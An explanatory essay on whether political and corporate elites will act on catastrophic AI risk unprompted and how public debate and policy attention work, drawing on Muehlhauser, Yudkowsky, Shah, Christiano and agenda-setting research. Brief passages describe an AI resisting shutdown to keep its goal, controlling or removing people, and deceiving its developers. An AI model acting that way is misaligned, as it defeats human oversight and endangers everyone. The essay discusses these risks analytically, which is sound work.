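# Will Elites Take AI Risk Seriously, and Do Serious Risks Get Better Public Debates?

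## What does it mean for elites to take a risk seriously?

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, such as humans losing control of it or dying out. One question is whether the politicians, officials and company leaders whose decisions matter most will act on this risk without anyone pressing them to. Another is whether people reason and argue better about a risk as it becomes more serious.

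If elites would act on a risk unprompted, researchers and campaigners who spend years warning them add little and could work on something else, but otherwise the warnings may decide the outcome. Luke Muehlhauser raised much the same issue in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013), when he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit that works on AI safety. He asked whether elites would cope "without the kinds of special efforts" that two early writers on the danger, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and MIRI's own Eliezer Yudkowsky, thought necessary. He sketched a hopeful argument without endorsing it, and in a follow-up post, *Elites and AI*, he answered "probably not".

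Elites learn about a danger partly from public debate, so the quality of that debate affects what they do. If debate improves as a danger grows, early confusion about AI will tend to clear up on its own. But people may instead become more stubborn as the stakes rise, in which case their thinking may be at its worst when a decision is needed.

Several companies are trying to build systems that match human experts at almost any mental task and then surpass them. Yoshua Bengio, who was then chairing an international scientific report on AI safety, argues in his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that nobody knows how to make such a system reliably do what its makers intend. The fear is that a system with a goal of its own could have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it could not reach the goal afterwards. If it were capable enough,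 its surest way of preventing that might be to control people or get rid of them. Bengio also fears that whoever controls such a system could use it to seize power.

Others dispute nearly every step. Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher and a friend of Bengio's, has debated him many times. Some sceptics think such machines are impossible or centuries away, while others think companies have every reason to build well-behaved ones. Some critics object that talk of catastrophe distracts from the harm AI already does to human rights. (The term "AI risk" does not cover that harm, nor does it cover job losses or fraud.) Bengio replies that because the stakes are so high, people who see no danger should have to produce very strong evidence. A sceptic can reject that rule without being wrong about computers, and experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

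### Who counts as an elite

Elites are the people whose decisions shape a country's or an industry's response to a risk: senior politicians and officials, company leaders, and the advisers they rely on. This is close to the usual definition in political science. In *Studying Elite vs Mass Opinion*, Hoffmann-Lange (2008) describes elites as holders of leading positions in powerful institutions and private organisations who can influence important decisions. Their influence may rest on political authority, judicial discretion, money, expertise or sway over public opinion. The group has no sharp boundary, and its membership varies with the subject and over time.

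In AI, membership of the elite can change quickly. MIRI's (2014) summary of an October 2013 strategy discussion lists Dario Amodei as a participant and describes him as a "post-doc in biophysics at Stanford". He now runs Anthropic, one of the companies building the most capable AI systems.

Members of this network want different things. *Who's Elite and How the Answer Matters to Politics* (2019) separates politicians and party officials from corporate, financial and other "interest elites", who try to influence the politicians and often prefer that the public know little about it. Politicians need votes, and Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, expects them to follow public opinion out of self-interest on issues that voters care about. This gives them less reason to act on a danger that voters ignore. Unelected officials can work for years on a problem no voter mentions,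 though they usually need a minister's backing to do much about it.

Company leaders probably know the technology best, and they profit from it. Bengio compares them to fossil fuel companies, because the firm takes the gain while everyone shares the risk. He adds that when the danger is so uncertain, developers can easily persuade themselves that they will find a solution in time. So a claim that "elites" take AI risk seriously may be true of government officials and false of company leaders, or the other way round. There is also less evidence about business leaders. Most surveys that cover both elites and the public compare members of parliament with voters, according to Hoffmann-Lange, and business leaders answer such surveys much less often than parliamentarians do.

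### From hearing of a risk to dealing with it

Health researchers use the precaution adoption process model to help explain why people who know about a hazard do nothing. *Wearable device-based interventions in heat-exposed outdoor workers* lists the model's seven stages: unaware of the hazard, aware but unengaged, undecided, decided against acting, decided in favour, acting, and maintaining the precaution. Separating the stages is useful because, as *Cognitive-behavioural theories and adherence* notes, people who have never heard of a hazard face different obstacles from people who know about it and choose not to act.

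Five ascending levels are enough to describe how seriously elites take a risk: having heard of it, believing in it, ranking it above other concerns, spending money or political capital on it, and responding to it adequately.

Having heard of a risk is the least demanding of these. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the soil, is the leading cause of lung cancer among non-smokers. *Using the precaution adoption process model and the health belief model* (Maier, Hayes and Munday, 2023) cites figures showing that in 2017, 52% of Canadian households outside apartment buildings had heard of radon and 7% had tested for it. The paper's own study followed Ontario homeowners who volunteered for a test. Of the 370 whose homes exceeded the World Health Organization's guideline and who answered at least one later survey, fewer than half (176) said they had done something about it within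 two years.

Maier and colleagues also found that seeing a benefit in fixing the problem went with progress to the next stage at every stage they studied, while thinking that an illness from radon would be serious did so only at some. If politicians are like homeowners, convincing them of a danger without offering a remedy they believe in may not lead them to act.

Believing in a risk is harder to observe, as the history of HIV shows. *Conceptual and methodological challenges to measuring political commitment to respond to HIV* (Fox, Goldberg and colleagues, 2011) reviews how researchers have judged governments' commitment. President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa had certainly heard of HIV, but he equivocated about the virology, and researchers took this as a lack of commitment. They took President Yoweri Museveni's willingness to speak openly about the disease in Uganda as a sign of commitment.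 But speech is weak evidence, because leaders gain from endorsing a policy that is popular or brings in foreign aid, whatever they think of it. Fox and colleagues borrow a distinction between "true believers" and "converts", who can adopt the same policy in name but carry it out very differently.

A leader may believe in a danger and still give it low priority. The World Economic Forum, which runs the Davos meetings, surveyed over 1,300 leaders and experts for its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026). When they picked a risk for 2026, 4% chose adverse outcomes of AI, which ranked eighth. Arab News (2026) reported in *Geoeconomic confrontation tops global risks in 2026* that AI ranked 30th over the next two years and fifth over the next ten. The World Economic Forum notes that none of the other 32 risks rose so steeply between the short term and the long term. Many of these respondents evidently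 believe that AI could do great harm, but expect it later. A minister with two years left in office has little reason to start with the risk ranked 30th. The category also covers much more than catastrophe, so the figures probably overstate concern about catastrophic AI risk. Bengio similarly complained in 2024 that many decision-makers knew AI might pose catastrophic risks but were not giving prevention enough priority.

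Spending on a risk is better evidence of seriousness than ranking it highly, because spending requires giving something up. Fox and colleagues advise counting money a government has paid out in preference to money it has pledged. They also treat new institutions as a form of commitment, because later governments find them hard to undo. Brazil set up its national AIDS commission early in the epidemic and South Africa set one up late, which some researchers interpret as a sign that Brazil's government was proactive and South Africa's was reactive. Leaders also show commitment by using political capital, the standing they lose when they force through something contested, though nobody keeps a record of how much they use.

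An adequate response is action that reduces a risk enough, not statements, hearings or token measures. A government can spend real money and still fall short. Botswana, for example, built effective policies for treating HIV but was less successful at preventing new infections. A good result also doesn't prove that a government responded well. In Zimbabwe, Kenya and Haiti, the share of people with HIV fell as behaviour changed, though none of their governments had stood out for its commitment to prevention. Fox and colleagues conclude that researchers must measure commitment separately from results and ask what would have happened without it.

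That comparison is even harder for AI. The absence of a catastrophe so far could mean that governments have acted well, that the danger is small, or that it has yet to arrive. What counts as "enough" also depends on how large the risk is, so two people who disagree about the danger can agree on everything a government has done about AI and still disagree about whether it was adequate.

### Seriousness, belief and salience

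A risk's actual seriousness is how likely and how large the harm is, whatever anyone believes. Its perceived seriousness is how likely and how large people believe the harm to be. Salience is how much weight people give an issue compared with other issues, for example when they vote.

The actual danger, its perceived seriousness and its salience can change separately, as the example of a town below an old dam shows. A crack spreads inside the wall where no inspector can see it. The danger has grown, but nobody in town thinks or does anything different. Then a television drama about a burst dam frightens everyone who watches it, and perceived seriousness jumps even though the wall has not changed since the week before. A month later, the town's largest employer closes. Residents are still as worried about the dam, but they vote on jobs at the next election. The dam has become less salient,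 although the danger and people's belief in it are unchanged.

The fall in salience needs no change of mind about the dam because attention is limited. Good Authority (2024), a political science site, makes the point with real cases: a pandemic or an economic crisis can push immigration out of voters' minds when nothing about immigration has changed. Wlezien puts it formally. Let *S* be what a voter wants on an issue, *Q* what policy or conditions deliver, and *b* the weight the voter gives the issue, with all of a voter's weights adding up to 1. In the simplest version,

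importance of the problem = *b* × |*S* − *Q*|.

A voter might give the economy a weight of 0.5 and AI risk a weight of 0.1. On a common scale, she is 2 points from satisfied with the economy and 8 points from satisfied with the handling of AI. Multiplying each weight by its distance gives 1.0 for the economy and 0.8 for AI. She will therefore name the economy if a pollster asks for the most important problem facing the country, even though she thinks AI is by far the worse problem. Because her weights must add up to 1, she can give AI more weight only by giving something else less.

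That standard polling question, which asks about the most important "problem", therefore mixes how much an issue matters to people with how badly they think it is going. Asking about the most important "issue" instead hardly helps. In *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, Jennings and Wlezien (2011) found the two sets of answers strikingly similar and concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive". AI's rise or fall on such a list may be a poor guide to whether people have come to fear it more.

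### What makes a debate good

The quality of a debate depends on how far its participants give reasons, answer opponents, follow the evidence and move towards accurate beliefs. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) introduced a tool for measuring the first two, the Discourse Quality Index. For each speech, coders note whether anyone interrupted the speaker, whether the speaker appealed to the common good or to a group's interest, how much respect they showed for other people and their arguments, and whether they looked for a compromise.

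They also grade the reasoning from 0 to 3. In the town below the dam, "drain the reservoir" would score 0. "Drain the reservoir, think of the school" would score 1, because the speaker leaves the link unstated. Explaining that water is getting into the crack and that the pressure could bring the wall down would score 2, and two complete arguments would score 3. But a complete argument scores the same whether its premise is true or false. Steenbergen and colleagues also did not assume that better deliberation leads to better decisions, and had begun a separate study to test it.

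Later work deals more directly with evidence. *From DQI to C-DQI* (2026) presents a codebook for committee debates in Israel's parliament, which covers whether politicians use expert knowledge or dismiss it for partisan reasons. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) collects separate definitions of cogency and civility. An argument is cogent if its premises are worth believing, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it, and a discussion is civil if the participants treat each other as equals and acknowledge some value in opposing claims.

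In practice, debates are often respectful without being well reasoned, or the reverse. André Bächtiger and Marina Lindell compared debates in four national parliaments with Europolis, a 2009 forum at which European citizens discussed migration with briefing papers and trained facilitators. About 4% of the citizens' speech was disrespectful, against 24% in the parliaments. But only about 10% of the citizens' speech reached the highest grades of justification, against 39% for the politicians. A debate can be both respectful and well reasoned. Swiss parliamentarians who discussed a language law in closed committee sessions, with little party conflict, reasoned better and were more polite than the parliamentary average.

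A debate can be polite and well argued and still reach a false conclusion. A town council could hold a courteous meeting about a cracked dam, hear every side, cite last year's inspection and wrongly agree that the wall is sound. An engineer who shouted over the mayor and called him a fool could still be right about the wall. The town would eventually find out whether the dam was safe, but nobody can yet check the final answer on AI risk. The most an observer can do is watch whether people on each side change their views when new evidence contradicts them.

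## Why might elites act on AI risk without special efforts?

In 2013, Muehlhauser made a hopeful argument with three premises, and he credited its structure to the researcher Carl Shulman. The premises are that visible signs will come before human-level AI does, that elites who see the signs will take safety measures, and that those measures will be good enough. If all three are true, governments and companies will cope without years of work by the few people who worried early.

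Muehlhauser warned that the argument was rough and not deductively valid. He called the first two premises only "likely", and a conclusion that depends on several likely claims can easily be unlikely.

### The case for each premise

The first premise rests on the fact that AI has usually improved gradually. New ideas often take years of tinkering to work well, and in 2013 the performance curves in vision, speech, games and robotics were mostly smooth. On this view, machines will match people on one test after another, at an increasing pace, and elites will find that hard to miss. Researchers could also track how good AI systems are at improving AI systems, since a machine that did this unaided might speed up its own progress. When somebody succeeds, other researchers at the time will probably understand why.

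However, nearly all of these are signs of capability. A minister who sees rising test scores learns that machines are getting better at tasks, but learns little about whether a machine would resist being switched off. She may see the scores only as a sign of economic growth.

The second premise has some precedent, since governments have funded searches for dangerous asteroids and spent heavily on climate change. Self-interest also favors action, because a leader who loses control of AI could die along with everyone else, whereas a leader whose country burns coal gets cheap power and leaves most of the damage to others. *Elites and AI* quotes Anna Salamon, a MIRI researcher, who argued that somebody would have profited if Germany had built the atomic bomb first, but nobody profits from an AI that kills everyone. Jonah Sinick, formerly of the charity evaluator GiveWell, added that even people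 who don't care about the distant future have a reason to prevent a catastrophe in the present. He also thought that the most powerful people tend to be the most rational, and that information about the danger would keep spreading.

But sharing a danger doesn't guarantee that each party will avoid it. Bengio's comparison of AI developers with fossil fuel companies applies here, and the economist James Miller described a military version of the problem. Suppose the United States and China can each build superhuman AI slowly, or quickly with a higher chance of destroying the world. If China goes slowly, the United States can win by hurrying. If China hurries, the United States would rather hurry too than let China win. China faces the same choice, so both hurry, though both would prefer that neither did.

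Miller found a similar incentive for investors. If a company will either make its shareholders rich or destroy the world, a buyer who cares only about money can ignore the second outcome, because anything he had kept instead would then be worthless. Even buyers who want to live may buy shares, since one person's purchase barely changes the odds of disaster.

Robin Hanson, another economist, replied briefly that Miller's assumptions were extreme and unlikely, but gave no reasons. Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that the first country to succeed gains control of everything. If a lead brings only a modest advantage, countries have less reason to hurry and can more easily agree to slow down.

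The third premise has less support. Leaders who don't understand AI can still find good advisers by following simple rules, such as looking for Nobel prizes. The easiest AI systems to build may be ones whose tendency to act on the world is easy for developers to adjust. Early systems could help solve the safety problems of later ones, and governments may be able to overcome arms races. One early objection was that rewards, trade and law may control a weaker machine but fail to control one much cleverer than people. Years of success with these methods could even persuade elites that they had already solved the problem.

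Muehlhauser had a doubt about each premise. He thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI would arrive without visible signals. He also thought elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning, and he expected their safety measures to be insufficient. The cryptographer Wei Dai, whose view also appears in *Elites and AI*, feared that elites would try to slow research down only at the last minute, probably too late to make a difference.

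### What three likely steps add up to

Putting rough numbers on the premises shows how quickly doubts accumulate. Let the chance of visible signs be 0.9, which is slightly more generous than Muehlhauser's own estimate. Suppose, purely for illustration, that elites who see the signs act on them with probability 0.8, and that their action is enough with probability 0.5. The chance that all three things happen is then

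0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36.

Someone could give every premise at least even odds and still think the hopeful story will probably fail. This holds even if the steps aren't independent, because the 0.8 is the chance of action given that signs have appeared, and the 0.5 is the chance of success given that elites have acted.

Raising the probability of the least likely step would increase the total most. If visible signs were certain, the total would rise only to 0.40, but if the measures had a 90% chance of being enough, it would rise to about 0.65. If these numbers are right, whether elites will know what to do is a bigger worry than whether they will notice AI.

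AI might turn out well even if one of the three steps fails, by luck or because safe systems are easy to build, so the overall chance of a good outcome is higher than 36%. If there is a 50% chance of that whenever a step fails, the overall chance is 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5, or 68%.

### What each side expected of other people in 2013

The five participants in the October 2013 discussion of MIRI's strategy had quite different expectations. They were Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky, Amodei, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and Jacob Steinhardt, a young machine-learning researcher. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published the transcript.

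Karnofsky was the most hopeful about governments. He hypothesised that once people recognise something as dangerous, they become serious about it and cooperate. He said that after a technology acquires military implications, it is "not that hard to get powerful people to back you up". Yet he still wanted MIRI to persuade academic AI researchers that the danger was real, a special effort that the hopeful argument makes unnecessary.

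Amodei suggested there might be a "watershed" moment when people agree that advanced AI is imminent and start to take its dangers seriously. He pointed out that NASA already took asteroids seriously. He also believed that DARPA, the American military's research agency, had for a time declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns, and he had found officials there more worried than he thought justified.

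Yudkowsky answered that officials respond to dangers they can understand. He ranked five from easiest to hardest to understand: asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and AI. He thought governments stop understanding somewhere between engineered viruses and nanotechnology. Asteroids are the easiest to understand, although they are a much smaller threat than global warming. If he was right, the success with asteroids is poor evidence about AI, because it reflects how easy asteroids are to explain.

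Steinhardt expected commercial motives to prompt much of the work on AI safety. People who want machines to carry out complicated tasks need ways to give the machines the right goals, so they have a reason to solve part of the safety problem long before AI surpasses humans. Yudkowsky asked who was working on it. Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, and Yudkowsky said he believed that would still be true in 30 years.

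Yudkowsky was wrong about that within six years. By 2019 OpenAI, a leading AI company, had a safety team that included Paul Christiano, who worked on how to make AI systems do what people intend. This counts against Yudkowsky's pessimism but only partly supports the hopeful argument. In 2013 Christiano had been developing mathematical work that came out of a MIRI workshop, so OpenAI owed part of its expertise to the special efforts in question.

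Muehlhauser gave "no one else will" as one of his reasons for MIRI to begin technical work. He also said he had talked to people who thought AI would probably be fine with weaker guarantees than engineers already require for an aircraft's autopilot.

Yudkowsky, the most pessimistic participant, said that if AI were going to cause a series of gradually larger disasters that people could plot on neat charts, he would be "much more optimistic" about how civilisation would handle it. He expected a sudden jump instead, so his disagreement with the hopeful argument was largely about its first premise.

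### Do people sleepwalk into disasters?

Pessimists may also underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming. In 2016 the philosopher Stefan Schubert suggested that forecasters make this mistake, which he called "sleepwalk bias". For example, Marx expected ruling classes to do nothing to avert revolution, and others predicted mass shortages or the failure of the world's computers at the start of 2000. Schubert thought many of these disasters could have happened if nobody had acted.

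He offered two explanations. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. People also confuse predictions with warnings. Someone who says "the dam will burst" may mean only that it will burst unless somebody repairs it. A flat prediction frightens people more than a conditional warning does, so those who want repairs have a reason to predict flatly that it will burst. If the dam is then repaired, their forecast looks too gloomy.

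Schubert claimed only that the bias is a reason to be somewhat less pessimistic, and that other considerations might outweigh it. His examples can't show how common the bias is, since it is just as easy to list disasters that happened despite warnings. Some of his critics also questioned how much foresight contributed to the good outcomes. The Cold War is a poor example of people foreseeing a disaster and avoiding it, because it ended without a nuclear exchange after several close calls and a Soviet collapse that surprised nearly everyone.

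AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) gives the most developed case that AI researchers in particular will not ignore the risk. AI Impacts is a research group that studies the likely effects of AI. Shah, then a doctoral student in AI safety at Berkeley, guessed very roughly that there was a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra help from longtermists, people who give heavy weight to the far future.

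His main reason was that AI will probably improve gradually, so systems would fail in small ways before they could fail catastrophically, and researchers would fix the underlying fault. He thought extinction would almost certainly require an AI to deceive people, and that a successful deception on that scale would probably follow earlier, clumsier attempts. When the interviewers suggested that developers might mistake an early deception for an ordinary malfunction, he admitted he had no particular argument against it.

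He did not expect a reckless race, because an AI that escapes control harms its makers too, whereas in a nuclear stand-off each side gains by being able to hurt the other. He also doubted that the race would have a finishing line, since each country would keep improving its systems and none could say that it had won. Hanson had not given reasons like these for rejecting Miller's assumptions.

Shah's example of researchers behaving well is less reassuring. After people noticed that AI systems were treating some groups unfairly, researchers did a great deal of work on fairness. Companies kept the systems running in the meantime, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. Repairing a product while customers use it makes sense when its faults do limited damage, but it would be disastrous with a fault that could kill everyone.

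His overall estimate depends heavily on his expectation that progress will be gradual. If AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, he put the chance of doom at 70% or perhaps more, though he trusted that figure even less than his others. Suppose he would give a good outcome a 95% chance if progress is gradual and a 30% chance if it is sudden. His overall estimate of 90% would then mean he thinks gradual progress is about 92% likely. Someone who shared his other views but thought gradual and sudden progress equally likely would estimate 62.5%.

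Shah later named another likely point of disagreement in an issue of his newsletter, *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*. He expected researchers to solve the problems they find, while others expect them to patch the symptoms in ways that fail on more capable systems. He agreed with another optimist that clean algorithmic problems are usually either solved within ten years or proved impossible. But he thought AI risk might take longer because it wasn't that kind of problem and still depended on intuitive ideas such as "trying to do something".

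Christiano was hopeful for a different reason. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he thought there were several "saving throws", a term from role-playing games for a further chance to escape harm after something has gone wrong. In the hopeful argument of 2013, one broken link is enough to cause failure, whereas with saving throws, every safeguard has to fail. If three independent safeguards each fail half the time, all three fail only 12.5% of the time. Much of the disagreement about elites is about which picture is more accurate and whether the safeguards are independent. A government that misunderstands AI, for instance, may get its laws, inspections and emergency plans wrong all at once.

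Shah's guess still left a 10% chance of extinction, and a commenter on *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* disputed the description of his 90% as unusually high for the field. Christiano considered the risk large, neglected and worth working on. Hanson was more sceptical about early work. AI Impacts' *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* quotes him complaining that as people moved away from the sudden scenario, he had not heard as many other reasons for starting early. Shah's point about messy problems is one possible answer, because a gradual warning helps only if it leaves enough time to fix the problem.

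### Why the signs may never settle the matter

Visible signs could also appear and fail to move anyone. Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) begins with a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups of three students neither reacted nor reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when seated with two actors feigning indifference.

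Yudkowsky concludes that people in a group hold back for fear of looking foolish. Smoke is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, since most alarms are false. But an alarm lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so nobody risks embarrassment by leaving. He predicts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, will have no such alarm. Each advance will be more like smoke, and respectable people will go on disputing what it means.

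Yudkowsky cites historical cases in which even insiders misjudged timing. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky also describes questioning a panel of eminent AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

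One of his readers illustrated the point with a twenty-sided die. Someone who keeps rolling until a 1 comes up should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. If AI breakthroughs arrive like that, a sensible forecaster will still expect a long wait the day before one, and the smooth curves behind the first premise won't help predict the date.

Other evidence in the essay is weaker. In a survey of 352 AI researchers, one group estimated a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Another group, answering a similar question about automating every occupation, estimated a 50% chance within 121 years. Yudkowsky takes the gap as a sign that the researchers were giving socially acceptable answers. But a reader pointed out that the second group had first estimated dates for several particular jobs,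 and may have given a later date for all occupations to stay consistent.

The essay also argues against the second premise, using what Yudkowsky calls the "law of continued failure". A country that protects its citizens' bank accounts with nine-digit numbers is not competent enough to fix the system after thieves publish a hundred million of them, because a country that could respond that well would not have made the mistake. By the same reasoning, institutions that handle AI badly now will handle it badly after a warning.

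This seems too strong as a general law. Institutions do sometimes reform after a disaster, and a voter or minister who ignored a distant danger may have been attending to nearer ones. The lack of an alarm also weakens the hopeful argument less than it seems to. Governments often act while experts disagree, so elites need enough powerful people to stop fearing ridicule, not a sign that nobody can dispute. Another reader suggested that people obey fire alarms because they have practised since childhood. A government could similarly choose a milestone in advance, even a somewhat arbitrary one, and rehearse what it would do when AI reached it.

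### Does neglect show that the risk is not real?

A sceptic could reply that if elites respond to real dangers and have mostly ignored AI risk, perhaps the risk isn't real. In 2013, the philosopher Nick Beckstead proposed a principle that seems to support the sceptic. He suggested that people use the "common sense" of a broad group of capable, trustworthy people as a prior, the view one starts from before weighing further evidence. By this principle, a small group that disagrees with nearly everyone competent should first suspect that it is wrong.

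Beckstead's principle, however, is about what such people would believe if they had one's evidence and were trying to be accurate. Elites who have never examined the case for AI risk haven't rejected it, and they may have had no reason to examine it. Bergal (2019), in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, reports Christiano's view that the evidence did not yet justify confident pessimism. If so, people who were calm in 2019 might become worried as AI approached human level.

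The participants in the 2013 conversation disputed this point too. Karnofsky thought that even brilliant academics choose their problems somewhat at random, so an important problem can easily be neglected. Amodei replied to Yudkowsky that one should doubt an observation that makes no sense given everything else one knows. Yudkowsky accepted that he might be mistaken. He said that if the NSA, an American intelligence agency, turned out to have a large secret project on the problem, his belief that people weren't working on it would have been false.

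Bayes' rule, which gives the proper way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much the neglect should count. Take 100 alleged dangers of which 20 are real, so that the prior is 20%. Suppose elites neglect 60% of the real ones and 95% of the unreal ones. They then neglect 12 real dangers and 76 unreal ones, and the chance that a neglected danger is real is

12 / (12 + 76) = 0.136, or about 14%.

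Neglect has lowered the probability from 20% to 14%, which would hardly change what anyone should do about a possible catastrophe. These figures are invented, and the result depends mainly on how often elites miss real dangers. If they missed only 5% of them, neglect would lower the probability to about 1%. So anyone who trusts elites to respond to danger should take their neglect seriously, while anyone who dismisses it because they think elites usually miss danger can't also rely on them to act later without help.

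Elites may overlook many real dangers, partly because they are busy competing with each other. A reader of *Elites and AI* quoted Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who found the politicians he had met thoughtful and well-meaning but said that 90% of their effort seemed to go into beating the other party.

Investors might be better judges, since they lose money when they are wrong. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish applied this idea to real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. Their reasoning starts from a standard model of saving, which in a simple form is

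*r* = *ρ* + *m* + *γg*.

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *m* is the yearly chance that everyone dies, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. People have less reason to save if they expect AI either to make them rich or to kill them, so borrowers must offer higher interest rates.

With impatience of 0.5%, growth of 1.5% and *γ* equal to 1, the rate is 2%. Growth of 10% would raise it to 10.5%, and a 5% yearly chance of extinction would raise it to 7%. Rates in 2023 were far below these levels, so the three economists concluded that markets did not expect either kind of transformation within about thirty years.

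That is real evidence against a large danger in the near future, but much weaker evidence against a smaller one. A 10% chance of extinction spread evenly over thirty years is about 0.35% a year, which would raise interest rates by roughly a third of a percentage point. A change in government borrowing could easily hide an increase that small. Investors who expect a catastrophe may also find it hard to correct the market. They can borrow cheaply and spend, or bet that rates will rise, but the bet pays only if other investors come to agree with them while there is still time to enjoy the money.

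Attention from elites needs the same scrutiny as neglect. With the figures above, elites attend to 8 real dangers and only 4 unreal ones, so a danger that gets their attention is about 67% likely to be real. This assumes that they seldom attend to a danger without good reason. But a politician may take up AI risk to outdo a rival country, a company may do so to burden its competitors with rules, and Yudkowsky thought that a general panic, if one came, might start with a Hollywood film. If such influences led elites to attend to 30% of unreal dangers and still only 40% of real ones, they would attend to 24 unreal dangers and 8 real ones, and their attention would raise the probability that a danger is real from 20% to just 25%. Attention is better evidence when elites give something up to act on it, because fewer other motives could explain it. For example, a company that holds back a profitable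 product because its own tests alarmed it gives better evidence of danger than a chief executive who signs a statement.

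## How does a problem win government attention?

A government can believe a danger is real for years and do nothing about it. Policy attention is the time and effort that governments spend on a problem, whether or not they act. It is scarce because a cabinet can discuss only a few subjects in a week and a legislature can hold only so many votes. According to the political scientists Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), a basic insight of the research is that problems do not get attention just because people think they are important. This counts against the second premise of the hopeful argument, that elites who see signs of danger will take safety measures.

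### Conditions, problems and open windows

John Kingdon gave the best-known account of how issues reach governments in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He separated conditions, which people put up with, from problems, which they think somebody should do something about. A leak in an old dam is a condition while residents accept it as normal for a dam of that age. It becomes a problem when they decide that the council should fix it, even if the leak is no worse. SuperSummary's guide to the book lists several influences on this shift, including people's values, comparisons with other countries and how people categorize the condition.

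How people categorise a problem suggests how to respond to it. Cairney and Zahariadis give the example of tobacco, which people have seen as a source of jobs and taxes, as a harmful product that adults are free to use, and as part of an epidemic. A minister who holds the first view has little reason to restrict smoking, even if she accepts that it kills. A minister who thinks of AI mainly as an industry may likewise respond to a more capable system with subsidies.

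Governments may not act even on a problem they recognise. Kingdon described three "streams" that flow through government largely independently. In the problem stream, officials learn that something is wrong from routine statistics, sudden events such as disasters, and the results of existing programmes. The policy stream consists of proposals, which specialists often work on for years before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream includes elections, changes of government and the public mood. Large changes in policy are most likely when the three streams come together.

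Suppose engineers have already planned and priced a repair to the dam, and a new mayor has just won office by promising public works. If the leak then floods a road, the mayor has a problem, a plan and a political reason to act at the same time. If the road had flooded before the engineers had a plan, the council might only have put up a warning sign. Kingdon called these brief openings policy windows. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity* quotes his warning that people who miss one "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along."

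The politics stream can change for reasons that have little to do with how bad a problem is. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports that American state legislators respond to both their constituents and national politicians in choosing what to work on, but that politically engaged partisans in their states influence them more strongly. Legislators may therefore spend no time on a danger that none of these people mention.

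Kingdon's theory is better at explaining a law after it has passed than at predicting one. An observer can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a favourable political moment behind a successful law, and can nearly always say that one of them was missing when no law passed. These three conditions are still a useful list of what a warning about AI would need besides being correct.

### Does attention fade?

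Attention may fade before a problem is solved. Downs (1972) argued in *Up and down with ecology* that public interest in most major American domestic problems follows a five-stage "issue-attention cycle".

In the pre-problem stage, conditions are bad and some experts are alarmed, but the public has hardly noticed. A dramatic series of events then brings "alarmed discovery", along with euphoric confidence that society can solve the problem quickly. The third stage begins as people realise what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem, as drivers who dislike smog benefit from their cars. In the fourth stage, some people get discouraged, some get bored and others find the subject so threatening that they avoid thinking about it. By then a newer issue is usually competing for their attention. Finally, the problem enters a long period in which interest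 revives only now and then, though the agencies and programmes that governments created at the height of the alarm usually survive.

Downs said that conditions are usually much worse before the public notices a problem than afterwards. He was thinking of poverty, racism and malnutrition. AI risk could instead get worse after the public notices it, since the danger may grow as systems become more capable. If the public became alarmed early and then lost interest, governments might pay the least attention when the danger was greatest.

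He thought only some problems go through the cycle. They tend to hurt a minority much more than the majority, to result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and to lack lasting excitement. AI risk clearly has the second feature, because AI companies and their customers benefit from the technology. It doesn't fit the first, because a catastrophe would hurt nearly everyone, though until one happens there are no victims to keep people interested. It also doesn't fit the third, at least for now, because a machine that escapes human control is an exciting subject.

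Downs based his theory on his impressions of environmental politics and did not test it with data. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it by counting how often an organisation in the American federal government was created, replaced or abolished. It found 2,071 such changes between March 1933 and July 1982. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak in changes. For instance, 61% of the changes in defence came in the 1940s, and 67% of those in environmental policy came between 1970 and mid-1982.

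Activity fell after a peak but usually stayed higher than before it. Welfare had 11 changes in the 1930s, 10 in the 1940s and 7 in the 1950s. The number jumped to 35 in the 1960s, when President Johnson declared his War on Poverty, and fell only to 25 in the following period. This supports Downs's claim that a burst of attention has lasting effects.

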